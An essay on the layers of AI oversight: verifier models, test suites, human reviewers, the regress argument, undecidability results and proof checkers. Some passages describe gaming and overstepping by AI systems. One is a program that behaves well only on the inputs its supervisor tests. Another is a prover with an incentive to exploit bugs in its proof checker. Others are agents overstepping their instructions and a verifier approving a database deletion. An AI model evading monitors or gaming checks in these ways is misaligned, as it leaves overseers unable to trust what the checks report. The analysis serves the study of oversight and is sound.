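# Which layers of AI oversight must be trusted without further verification

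## Layers of oversight and what it means to trust one

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, so that people can catch errors and harmful actions before they cause damage. The AI system being checked is the *overseen system*. A *verifier* is a program, another AI model or a person that accepts or rejects its output. Organisations usually stack several verifiers, and because each can be wrong, they often add more to check the existing ones. Each verifier in the stack, and each component that the verifiers depend on, is a *layer*. No stack is endless, so the question is which layers people can rely on without checking them, and what could justify that reliance.

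### Why models check models

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. The term's meaning has changed over time, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In their account, Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term therefore covers shortages of both reviewers' time and their ability.

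Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new software code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume threatens to leave human reviewers without enough time to check the code long before it gets too hard for an expert to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The usual remedy is to put a *verifier model*, an AI model that checks the overseen system's work, between people and that system. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to researchers, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) explained why this might work, using the example of a model that writes a whole code base. A person looking for subtle bugs in the code will miss many. But if a second model points to a suspect line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm or dismiss one claim, which is much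 easier. More elaborate attempts to get this kind of help include debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, and nested oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger successor.

OpenAI built an early version, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Evaluators preferred its critiques of faulty code to human-written ones in 63% of cases. By late 2025 a model reviewed every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) in OpenAI's internal repositories, according to Trębacz (2025), one of its developers, in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. But people then depend on the assistant, and Leike conceded that it is hard to know when to trust it once it does work they cannot evaluate directly.

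### One patch and the layers that check it

Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that edits and runs code on its own, writes a patch for a payment program. First, a test suite, which is a set of small programs, calls the code and compares the results with the expected ones. If the tests pass, a verifier model reads the patch alongside the rest of the code and accepts it or objects. A human engineer then reads one in ten of the accepted patches, and the others go straight into the product. All of this depends on the logs that record what the agent changed and what the tests returned, and on the hardware that everything runs on, though few people would think of either as oversight.

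When a test suite fails a correct patch, a developer can discover the mistake by investigating the rejection. When it passes a faulty one, the mistake comes to light only if somebody reviews the patch anyway or the fault reaches a customer, who might be charged twice. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, four open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, though some of these rejections concerned only style. That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they accepted just 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had actually merged.

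A patch's author has to investigate the verifier model's comments to discover which are false alarms, and this can be slow. Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that had looked wrong before finding that the model was right. Missed bugs are discovered later, if at all, when someone has to repair code already in use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the written account of the same work, reports that authors changed their code after 46% of the model's comments on wholly AI-written pull requests, against 53% for human-written ones. These rates help show whether the comments are worth reading, but they don't measure how many bugs the model missed.

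Ordinary work reveals almost nothing about how carefully a human engineer reviews code, because an approval looks the same whether or not the engineer read the patch. Finding out requires planting a fault. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it acted, and the experimenters swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's verifier model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers in a throwaway environment probably take less care than engineers guarding their own code, but 13.6% is still very low.

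Log failures are even harder to detect because a dropped entry leaves no trace, and every verifier that relies on the log will miss it too. Someone could find the loss only by comparing the log with a separately kept record, or by deliberately causing an event and checking whether the log recorded it. Some hardware faults, such as a crash, are obvious, but a machine that silently corrupts a test result appears to work normally.

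### False acceptance and false rejection

A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes an output that is wrong, and a *false rejection* when it fails an output that is right. Pushing one rate down tends to push the other up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has figures for a verifier model that works in two stages. The quick opening stage, tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the quick one blocked cut false rejections to 0.4%, but false acceptances rose to 17%. (The dangerous set held only 52 real cases, so 17% means about nine of them.)

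To illustrate the effect of such rates with invented numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 patches are faulty. The test suite accepts 25% of the faulty patches and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The verifier model accepts 20% of the faulty patches that reach it and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The engineer reads 10% of the remaining patches, recognises half of the faulty ones among them, and never rejects a sound patch.

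| Layer | Faulty patches seen | Faulty patches accepted | Sound patches seen | Sound patches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite | 200 | 50 | 800 | 40 |
| Verifier model | 50 | 10 | 760 | 38 |
| Engineer, reading 73 of 732 | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 72 | 0 |

The two automated layers reduce the share of faulty patches from 20% to 1.4%, but they also remove 78 sound patches. The engineer barely changes the batch. The engineer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one fault, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the other patches are clean.

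Sampling does better at exposing a layer that has failed badly. If a share *p* of items is faulty, a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether engineers understand their own projects. For a 90% chance of finding a failure, they need nine audits if the failure rate is 25% and 45 if it is 5%. These figures assume that the examiner recognises every failure. An examiner who recognises only half of them would need 91 audits at the 5% rate.

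The least certain number in the invented batch is the one-in-five rate at which the verifier model accepts faulty patches. That rate has to hold for faulty patches that have already passed the tests, which are likely to be the subtle ones. A model that accepts one in five faulty patches in general might accept three in five of these, and thirty faulty patches would then reach the engineer instead of ten.

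In real deployments, overseers rarely know which actions were faulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which agents may act without approval. The other 720 went to a verifier model, which approved 713 and denied 7. These counts don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To estimate that, OpenAI had to construct cases whose right answer it already knew. The verifier denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

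### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. Anderson's *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook, takes this definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Unlike in everyday speech, calling something trusted in this sense doesn't praise it. Anderson's example is an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted because the keys' secrecy depends on him, but he is not trustworthy.

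A layer of AI oversight is *trusted* if people rely on it in such a way that its failure would break the guarantee they want. A trusted layer may not be *trustworthy*, which here means reliable enough for the use people make of it. Requiring that it never fail would be too strict. A guarantee's *trusted base* is all the components whose correctness it assumes.

A layer is therefore trusted when no other layer could catch its failure. Say the payment company wants a guarantee that no patch that double-charges customers goes live. If the test suite misses such a patch, the verifier model may still catch it, so a failure of the tests alone need not break the guarantee. But nine in ten accepted patches go live without a human reading them, and for those the verifier model is the last check. The company trusts it on those patches, even though its process diagram might suggest that a human makes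 the final decision. The logs and the hardware are in the trusted base for every patch. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox is also in the trusted base for the 9,280 actions that no verifier model reviewed.

Trust can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and in the talk Trębacz says that people have begun to rely on the model in this way. The model is no more reliable than before, but its misses do more harm because the people around it have stopped checking.

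### Unchecked, uncheckable, or not worth checking

"We trust this layer without verification" can mean three quite different things.

Trusting a layer can mean relying on it when nobody has checked it, although somebody could. The remedy in that case is to check it. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks with tests attached, was one such layer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company recommended the benchmark to other developers, later audited it, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned and so rejected working solutions, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones.

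Trusting a layer can mean that nobody could check it. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points out that testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and that other components cannot be tested without exposing workers to toxic or flammable material. But "could not" nearly always needs a qualifier. The plant cannot fire the canister it needs to keep, but it could fire others from the same batch. An engineer who cannot judge a patch in ten minutes might be able to in two days. When someone declares an AI verifier uncheckable, it helps to ask who could not check it and what time and resources they would have had.

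Trusting a layer can also mean that it needs no check, because its failures would be obvious or do little harm. Anthropic treats its verifier model's false rejections roughly this way. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another route, so a mistaken block only leads to a retry. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the model wrongly approves the deletion of a production database. A layer can therefore need no check for false rejections while its false acceptances are dangerous and go unnoticed.

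The claim that a layer's failures would show also assumes that somebody is looking where they would appear. Tests that reject correct patches should be easy to notice, but on SWE-bench Verified the rejections were easy to mistake for limits of the AI models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, which found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. The claim therefore needs evidence too, and gathering that evidence is another check, which gives the regress argument its force.

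### A reviewer who reads only the summary

If the engineer in this example read only the verifier model's summary of each patch before clicking approve, would there still be a human layer?

The engineer cannot catch bugs that the verifier model missed, because they do not appear in the summary. Every false acceptance caused by a missed bug therefore becomes a false acceptance by the engineer. The engineer can still catch a problem that the model described but accepted, or a patch that does something nobody wanted.

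The SWE-Bench Pro audit includes a similar comparison. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and people then reviewed them in two ways. In one, a researcher read summaries written by AI agents that had investigated each task, and judged 200 tasks broken. In the other, five experienced engineers per task formed their own view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before seeing any AI analysis, and judged 249 broken. The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the summary-based review for 4.1%. Five readers may find more problems than one, and there is no answer key to show who was right, but OpenAI concludes that the summary-based review undercounted. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both relied entirely on the filter for those.

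Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far in holding that approving AI-written work without comprehension is meaningless. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A rejected plan is not necessarily a bad one, but people evidently do engage with a description of the work in terms of what they want done. The engineer with the summaries may therefore be a real check on whether a patch *should* exist, though not on whether it works.

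On the second matter, the company trusts the verifier model without verification, and the three meanings help specify how. If the engineer has the skill and time to inspect the patches, the model's verdicts are merely unchecked. If there are 700 patches a day and one engineer, the verdicts are uncheckable at that staffing. They would need no check only if bad patches reliably came to light soon after release and were easy to undo, which seems unlikely for a program that moves money. The company can test how much the engineer adds by submitting a patch with a known bug and a clean summary; if the engineer approves it, the verifier model was the last check on that bug.

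## The regress argument and the possible answers to it

On most patches, the payment company's last check is a verifier model that nobody checks. The company could buy another model to review the verifier's verdicts, but then nobody would check the new model. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects versions of this worry from mathematics and computer science. In one, the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues argue that whoever checks a proof can make a mistake, so another agent has to check the checking, and "eventually one runs out of agents who could check the proof".

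Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People may rely on a layer only if someone has established that it is reliable.
2. Only another source can establish this.
3. People may use that other source only if someone has established that it is reliable too.
4. No series of checks is infinite.

Therefore, people may not rely on any layer.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow as stated, because two verifiers could verify each other, and that series is finite. The argument is valid if "another source" means one that doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the layer in question. Anyone who wants to keep relying on something then has to reject a premise. There is good reason to suspect one of the premises, because the same argument would also rule out relying on thermometers, arithmetic and our own eyes.

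### Testing the premises

The strength of the regress argument depends on how firmly someone must establish that a layer is reliable. If the standard is certainty, the argument is probably right but not very interesting, since practical systems such as payment systems operate without certainty. Yampolskiy applies this standard when he concludes that a chain of verifiers never gives a 100% guarantee, only a probability of correctness that keeps rising as the chain grows. Even this overstates the benefit of a longer chain, since an extra verifier that makes the same mistakes as the existing ones adds almost nothing. He infers that AI is unverifiable, but also writes that probabilistic methods can give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If the standard is instead enough evidence for how the layer is used, the premise is much more plausible, and the evidence required varies with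 the stakes.

The claim that a layer cannot establish its own reliability is also plausible. Yampolskiy points out that a self-verifying program could contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. But the outside evidence doesn't have to come from another verifier of the same kind. An engineer can test a bug-finding model by planting a bug. The engineer may be much worse than the model at finding bugs, but only has to remember which one they planted.

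This weakens the claim that the new source needs *the same* support as the old one. It still needs support, but for an easier claim, since knowing that you planted a bug is easier than finding one that somebody else left. A regress is hopeless if every step is as hard as the last, but if the steps get easier, it may reach a claim that nobody has a serious reason to doubt. However, the evidence may also get less relevant, because a model that finds planted bugs may still miss natural ones.

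The remaining premise, that no series of checks is infinite, is true of checks people actually carry out. Some philosophers reply that a justification needs an endless supply of available reasons, without anyone having to go through them all.

### Where a chain of reasons can go

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace the regress problem to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. If you ask people for their reasons, and then for the reasons behind those, they can continue forever, stop somewhere, or go round in a circle. Agrippa's school thought that none of these justified anything and recommended suspending judgement. Each option now has defenders. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists accept finite chains of reasons without repeats, coherentists (in the simplest version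 of their view) accept finite chains with repeats, and infinitists accept endless chains without repeats.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Sceptics object that stopping at such a belief must be arbitrary, because giving a reason for stopping there would continue the chain. Foundationalists usually answer that a feature of a belief, such as coming directly from experience, can justify it even if the believer never offers that feature as a reason.

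For a stack of verifiers, foundationalism means choosing a stopping point and being able to say why it is suitable. The stopping point might be a proof checker small enough for people to read in full. The payment company also has a stopping point, but only because its budget ran out there. Yampolskiy's catalogue of verifiers includes a stopping point called an "axiomatically correct" verifier, whose correctness people accept without justification, as mathematicians accept an axiom.

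Coherentists think that reasons come in "large mutually supporting packages" (Aikin 2018, *Epistemic infinitism*). In a coherentist stack, the tests, the verifier model, the engineer and the customers' complaints are all evidence about one another. If a patch passes the tests but the model flags it, the engineer investigates and learns something about both the tests and the model. Many organisations already work roughly this way. But verifiers can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement is good evidence only if their errors are not strongly correlated.

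Peter Klein is the main modern infinitist. In *Infinitism*, he describes a regress that starts with a request for a reason, then a reason for that reason, and so on. He doesn't ask anyone to finish the series. Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote his explanation of why people stop in practice, which begins "We get tired. We have to eat." He does require that a further reason exist and that people be able to look for it when somebody raises a doubt.

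An infinitist company would treat no layer as exempt from questions. It would stop checking when nobody had a reason to press further, but it would keep the logs, old model versions and rejected patches so that it could resume. That policy would be hard to object to, but it is a weak basis for relying on a layer today. Fumerton (2014) argues in *Infinitism* that Klein may have explained what makes a belief defensible, but not what makes it justified. This difference matters in practice for verifiers, because a check that the company could run but hasn't run does not catch any bugs. Turri also argues, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, that a foundationalist can give further reasons for a questioned claim as well as an infinitist can.

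### Evidence from the source under test

Suppose you look out the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone else could tell whether you are right. They could look too, or set up a camera and look at the photograph. Whatever equipment they add, somebody eventually has to use their senses to read it.

This causes trouble for the obvious way to argue that perception is reliable, which is to list many perceptual beliefs, note that, say, 97% were true, and generalise. People can collect those premises only by relying on perception, which Alston calls *epistemic* circularity. The argument is not *logically* circular, because the conclusion isn't among the premises. Alston calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible, though not proved,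 that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

A verifier model is not basic in Alston's sense, because people can test it with planted bugs or by running the patches it accepted. A team that grades a verifier model against labels the same model wrote has chosen an avoidable circularity, and the result is worthless as a measurement. *Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* sets out the track-record argument in steps, beginning with what the source indicated and then what was true. If the list of truths comes from the source itself, the two lists will match however unreliable the source is. A model that accepts one faulty patch in five, and always repeats its verdicts, would score 100% against its own labels.

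Human judgement as a whole is a better candidate for a basic source, because every evaluation of it ends with a person interpreting the results. Yampolskiy similarly observes that chains of verifiers typically end with a single human whose internal workings nobody can verify. But a *particular* engineer's judgement is not basic, since colleagues can check it. Alston also notes that people can define a source broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability may differ accordingly. Likewise, a verifier model's error rate on faulty patches in general may differ from its error rate on faulty patches that have passed the tests.

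### Being reliable before anyone has shown it

Reliabilists reject the opening premise. Among the philosophers Alston cites, David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick connect knowledge with reliability, and Alvin Goldman makes reliability the basic criterion of justification. On such views, a source must be reliable to give knowledge, but nobody needs to have shown that it is. A child can know that there is a tree ahead without having any view about how accurate eyesight is.

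If reliabilists are right, even the circular track-record argument may work. If perception is in fact reliable, people know each premise on the list and can infer the general conclusion from them. Alston calls his findings about such arguments mixed but mostly optimistic.

I think the reliabilist reply is right about the patches but doesn't help the company much. If the verifier model is reliable, its approvals are mostly correct, whether or not anyone has tested it. But people with an unreliable model could reason the same way. A company deciding which model to buy, or whether to let one approve payments code alone, needs evidence that distinguishes a reliable model from an unreliable one. Alston describes a related case, in which a person forms beliefs as carefully as anyone could expect, but in abnormal conditions they can't detect. That person is blameless but still unreliable. An engineer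 could likewise be blameless for trusting a bad verifier model, even though customers would be charged twice as a result.

A layer can be trustworthy even if no one has evidence that it is, but a decision to rely on it needs some evidence. Because evidence comes in degrees, we can ask how much an unchecked layer at the far end of a chain affects confidence in the layer at the near end.

### How much the far end matters

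Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer this question for chains of reasons, and their mathematics carries over. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the layer in use is trustworthy, *p*₁ the probability that the layer checking it is trustworthy, and so on up to *p*ₘ at the far end. Suppose that a layer is trustworthy with probability 0.9 if the next layer is trustworthy, and with probability 0.2 if the next layer is not. Adding up the two cases gives

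*p*₀ = 0.9*p*₁ + 0.2(1 − *p*₁) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*₁.

The same equation connects *p*₁ to *p*₂, and substituting repeatedly gives

*p*₀ = 0.2(1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ᵐ⁻¹) + 0.7ᵐ*p*ₘ.

Only the last term depends on the far end of the chain, and each extra step multiplies that term by 0.7. After ten steps the multiplier is 0.028, so the far end can change the answer by less than three percentage points. As the chain grows, the rest of the sum approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67.

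| Steps to the far end | *p*₀ if the far end is untrustworthy | *p*₀ if the far end is trustworthy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| No end | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect *fading foundations*. They use it to argue against the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that an endless chain of merely probable reasons would drive the probability of the conclusion to zero. The influence of the most distant reasons goes to zero, but the conclusion can keep a substantial probability.

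This apparent way out of the regress, in which the last layer needn't matter, depends on the 0.2 chance that a layer is trustworthy *even though the layer checking it is not*. That chance doesn't come from good checking, and presumably reflects how well people build verifiers in the first place. If it were zero, *p*₀ would be 0.9ᵐ*p*ₘ, which is at most 0.35 after ten steps and keeps falling with more.

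A longer chain isn't necessarily better, either. If the far end is trustworthy, moving it from one step away to ten lowers *p*₀ from 0.90 to 0.68. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's tables, the probability of the conclusion falls from 0.935 to 0.8 as the chain lengthens, and the added length only brings it closer to its limiting value. A company that has one good check should put it as close to the work as possible.

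Real stacks are also short, and after three steps the far end can still move the answer by 34 percentage points. The influence fades more slowly when the links are strong. In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's main example, a bacterium has some trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 otherwise. The limit is again two thirds, but each step multiplies the far end's influence by 0.97, so 74% of it remains after ten steps. In an exceptional class of chains, the links approach certainty so quickly that the influence never disappears. In one of the book's examples, half of it survives an infinite chain. Stacks that aim at strict guarantees are close to this class, because if the correctness of each layer follows almost entirely from that of the next, a bad base can make every layer above it wrong.

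A more basic objection is that someone has to know the 0.9 and the 0.2. Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, argued that conditional probabilities are ratios of unconditional ones, so people who cannot determine the unconditional probabilities cannot determine the conditional ones either. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities can equally well be the ones we estimate from observation. That is reasonable for bacteria, where a biologist can examine many mothers and daughters, but the biologist still needs a way to tell which ones have the trait. To estimate the figures for verifiers, someone would have to collect many pairs of layers and classify each layer as trustworthy or untrustworthy by some method outside the chain, and the regress argument then applies to that method.

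Rough guesses at the conditional probabilities wouldn't be enough. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give bounds for cases where these probabilities are uncertain. If the 0.9 could be anything from 0.8 to 0.95, and the 0.2 anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit could be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.86. The probabilistic regress refutes the claim that an endless chain could never support anything, but the payment company can't use it to find out how reliable its verifier model is. For that, the company needs cases whose right answers it already knows.

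### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some recent papers go further and present the regress as a consequence of mathematics, relying mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a checker program could tell, for every other program, whether it would ever charge a customer twice. For any program *M* that has nothing to do with payments, one could write a new program that runs *M* and, if *M* finishes, charges a customer twice. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether *M* finishes. But Alan Turing had already shown that no program can determine this for every *M* (the halting problem), so the checker cannot exist.

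The same argument works for any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it, but not for properties of a program's text, such as its length. It only rules out a checker that is right about *every* program. It's easy to verify, for example, that a program that prints one word and stops will never charge a customer twice.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that if a rule for self-modification turns at least some safe programs into unsafe ones, and certain technical conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will change whether it is safe. He then imagines a tower in which one general AI system supervises another, a third supervises the supervisor,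 and so on. Since each supervisor is also a general, self-modifying system, he concludes that its continued correctness is undecidable and that no finite tower gives a guarantee.

The last step doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. Undecidability means that no single method correctly answers every question in an infinite family. Whether one particular supervisor will remain correct is a single question, and the theorem doesn't show that it is unanswerable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses, does imply that any suitable fixed set of axioms leaves some true statements about programs unprovable, but nothing shows that the safety of the supervisor actually built is among them. A finite tower still has an unchecked top, but this follows from the regress argument without Rice's theorem.

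Gumbau Mezquita also argues that weaker supervisors can't help, because a system can evade them. He constructs a program that behaves well on exactly the inputs the supervisor tests and badly on all others. This construction assumes that the supervisor looks only at behaviour on a finite list of inputs that the program's designer knows in advance. The proof doesn't cover a supervisor that reads the code. A supervisor that picks its tests at random after the program is written would probably catch this particular program, though not one that misbehaves on a single rare input.

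Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, derives a trilemma: no verification procedure can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections while keeping its running time polynomial in the size of the system. Part of the proof uses known results on how hard it is to verify programs and neural networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, perfect verification is impossible by Rice's theorem. For ordinary feed-forward networks, it is possible but NP-hard, so on standard assumptions no method is fast in every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly in the class that Rice's theorem covers, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

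The other part concerns testing, which a family of very simple systems can illustrate. Each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never tests such an input can't tell them apart. If it must never accept a misaligned system, it has to reject both. Agarwal shows that with *n* tests, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds in the worst place, a deterministic verifier wrongly rejects aligned systems across at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range, which is 5% for nine tests.

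But a verifier that can read θ needs no tests. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the whole system as input, while the proof assumes that it learns only from the system's answers, so the result applies to black-box testing and not to every possible verifier. The limits of black-box testing still matter a great deal in practice, because nobody can read the safety of a large neural network from its parameters as easily as they can read θ.

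Agarwal also shows that people can have any two of the three properties, and demonstrates one combination on a tiny neural network. A fast method that never wrongly certifies anything could certify the required behaviour on boxes covering up to 49% of the intended region. On boxes covering 64% or more, it returned no verdict. (The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so some of these refusals may have been correct.)

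These are worst-case results. Großmann (2026) uses them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue that nobody can certify alignment in general across open-ended conditions, but says they don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Systems built to come with proofs

If the problem is that no checker can handle every program, one response is to accept only some programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, combined only by operations proven to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

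Their simplest example is whether a system always finishes its computation. Each layer of a feed-forward network takes a fixed amount of work, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. They then describe a filter that works for any model that finishes, in which a *judge function* examines each output and replaces the ones it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system therefore never emits an output that the judge function rejects, whatever the model does internally.

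Gumbau Mezquita's objection is that such a guarantee covers one fixed system, and a self-modifying system soon becomes a different one. This is a good reason not to extend an old certificate to a new version. But he also grants that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the modifications that a system can make, and that people can stop a system after each change and verify it again. (If the system itself has to prove that its successors are safe, there is a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.)

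Another option is *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever supplies a program must attach a proof that it is safe. The verifier then only has to check the steps of the proof, which can be fast, instead of discovering whether the program is safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recommends this direction after proving that, beyond some level of complexity, no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. As with Rice's theorem, the limit is on handling every case, and a verifier that requires proofs can reject the cases that lack them.

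In terms of Agarwal's trilemma, this approach tolerates false rejections in return for speed and no false acceptances. Gumbau Mezquita considers that a serious sacrifice, because the system rejects legitimate actions whose proofs are too long. How serious it is depends on the application. If the payment company rejects a sound patch because the coding agent couldn't prove it sound, the agent can rewrite the patch so that it is easier to prove. In an emergency, the delay from such a rejection could do serious harm.

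Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every input is infeasible for all but tiny systems, since a system with a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. They also acknowledge that even if a language model is guaranteed to finish each reply, an agent that calls it in a loop might never stop, and that approving each reply doesn't amount to approving what the agent does overall. They suggest forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

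The judge function is the difficulty most relevant to the regress. Engineers could formally state, and perhaps prove, that no patch to a small payment program charges a customer twice for the same order. The company would then be trusting the proof checker, the formal statement and the hardware, but not the coding agent. There is no such formal statement for the requirement that no patch does anything customers would reasonably object to, so the judge function would have to be a person or a trained model. The guarantee would then be only that the system obeys its judge, and if the judge wrongly accepted a patch, the system would accept it too. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical difficulty.

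## Proof checkers and other verifiers small enough to inspect

If the payment company accepts only patches that come with a proof, it no longer has to trust the coding agent about the property proved. It has to trust the proof checker instead, which helps only if the checker is easier to trust than the agent. It often is, because a proof checker can be short enough for one person to read.

A proof system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it writes out its proofs in enough detail for a small separate program to check them. The part that finds the proofs can then be large and hard to understand, because it stays outside the trusted base. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the proof-checking system Automath in the 1960s.

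### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, has an example small enough to check by hand. Put in terms of two switches, x and y, it consists of four rules:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

The claim is that no setting of the switches obeys all four. Anyone can confirm this by trying the four possible settings, but 300 switches would have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large search program, called a *solver*, may still find a short proof. In this case the proof has two lines:

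5. x is on (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4).

To check line 5, the checker first sets x to off. Rule 1 then forces y to be on, which breaks rule 2, so x must be on. For line 6, x is on, so rule 3 forces y to be on, which breaks rule 4. The checker never has to search, because each line lists the earlier lines it depends on.

Suppose some setting obeyed the four original rules. It would also obey every line the checker accepts, because the checker accepts only lines that follow from earlier ones. But no setting obeys a contradiction, so the checker could never have accepted one. This argument holds no matter who wrote the proof or why. The checker rejects a bad line even if the prover is careless or dishonest. If the prover can't find a proof of something true, the result is only a false rejection.

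The argument assumes that the checker works as designed. Philipp reports that lrat-check, an existing checker for proofs of this kind, accepted a contradiction that cited no earlier lines, and so certified that a problem with a solution had none. A prover rewarded for passing the check has an incentive to look for such bugs. The checker therefore has to withstand inputs designed to fool it, which is harder than catching accidental errors.

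Another assumption is that the proof is about the problem the person had in mind. Sundance, a solver that Philipp tested, ignored commands to withdraw an earlier assumption. The test script assumed that x equals 1, withdrew that, and then asked whether x could equal 2. Sundance returned "no", with a valid proof that x can't equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's own checker correctly accepted the proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

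Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its *kernel* is the small component that must accept every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, the library Lean users share. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

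The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct. It follows four criteria from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published nine days earlier.

The statement has to be right. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

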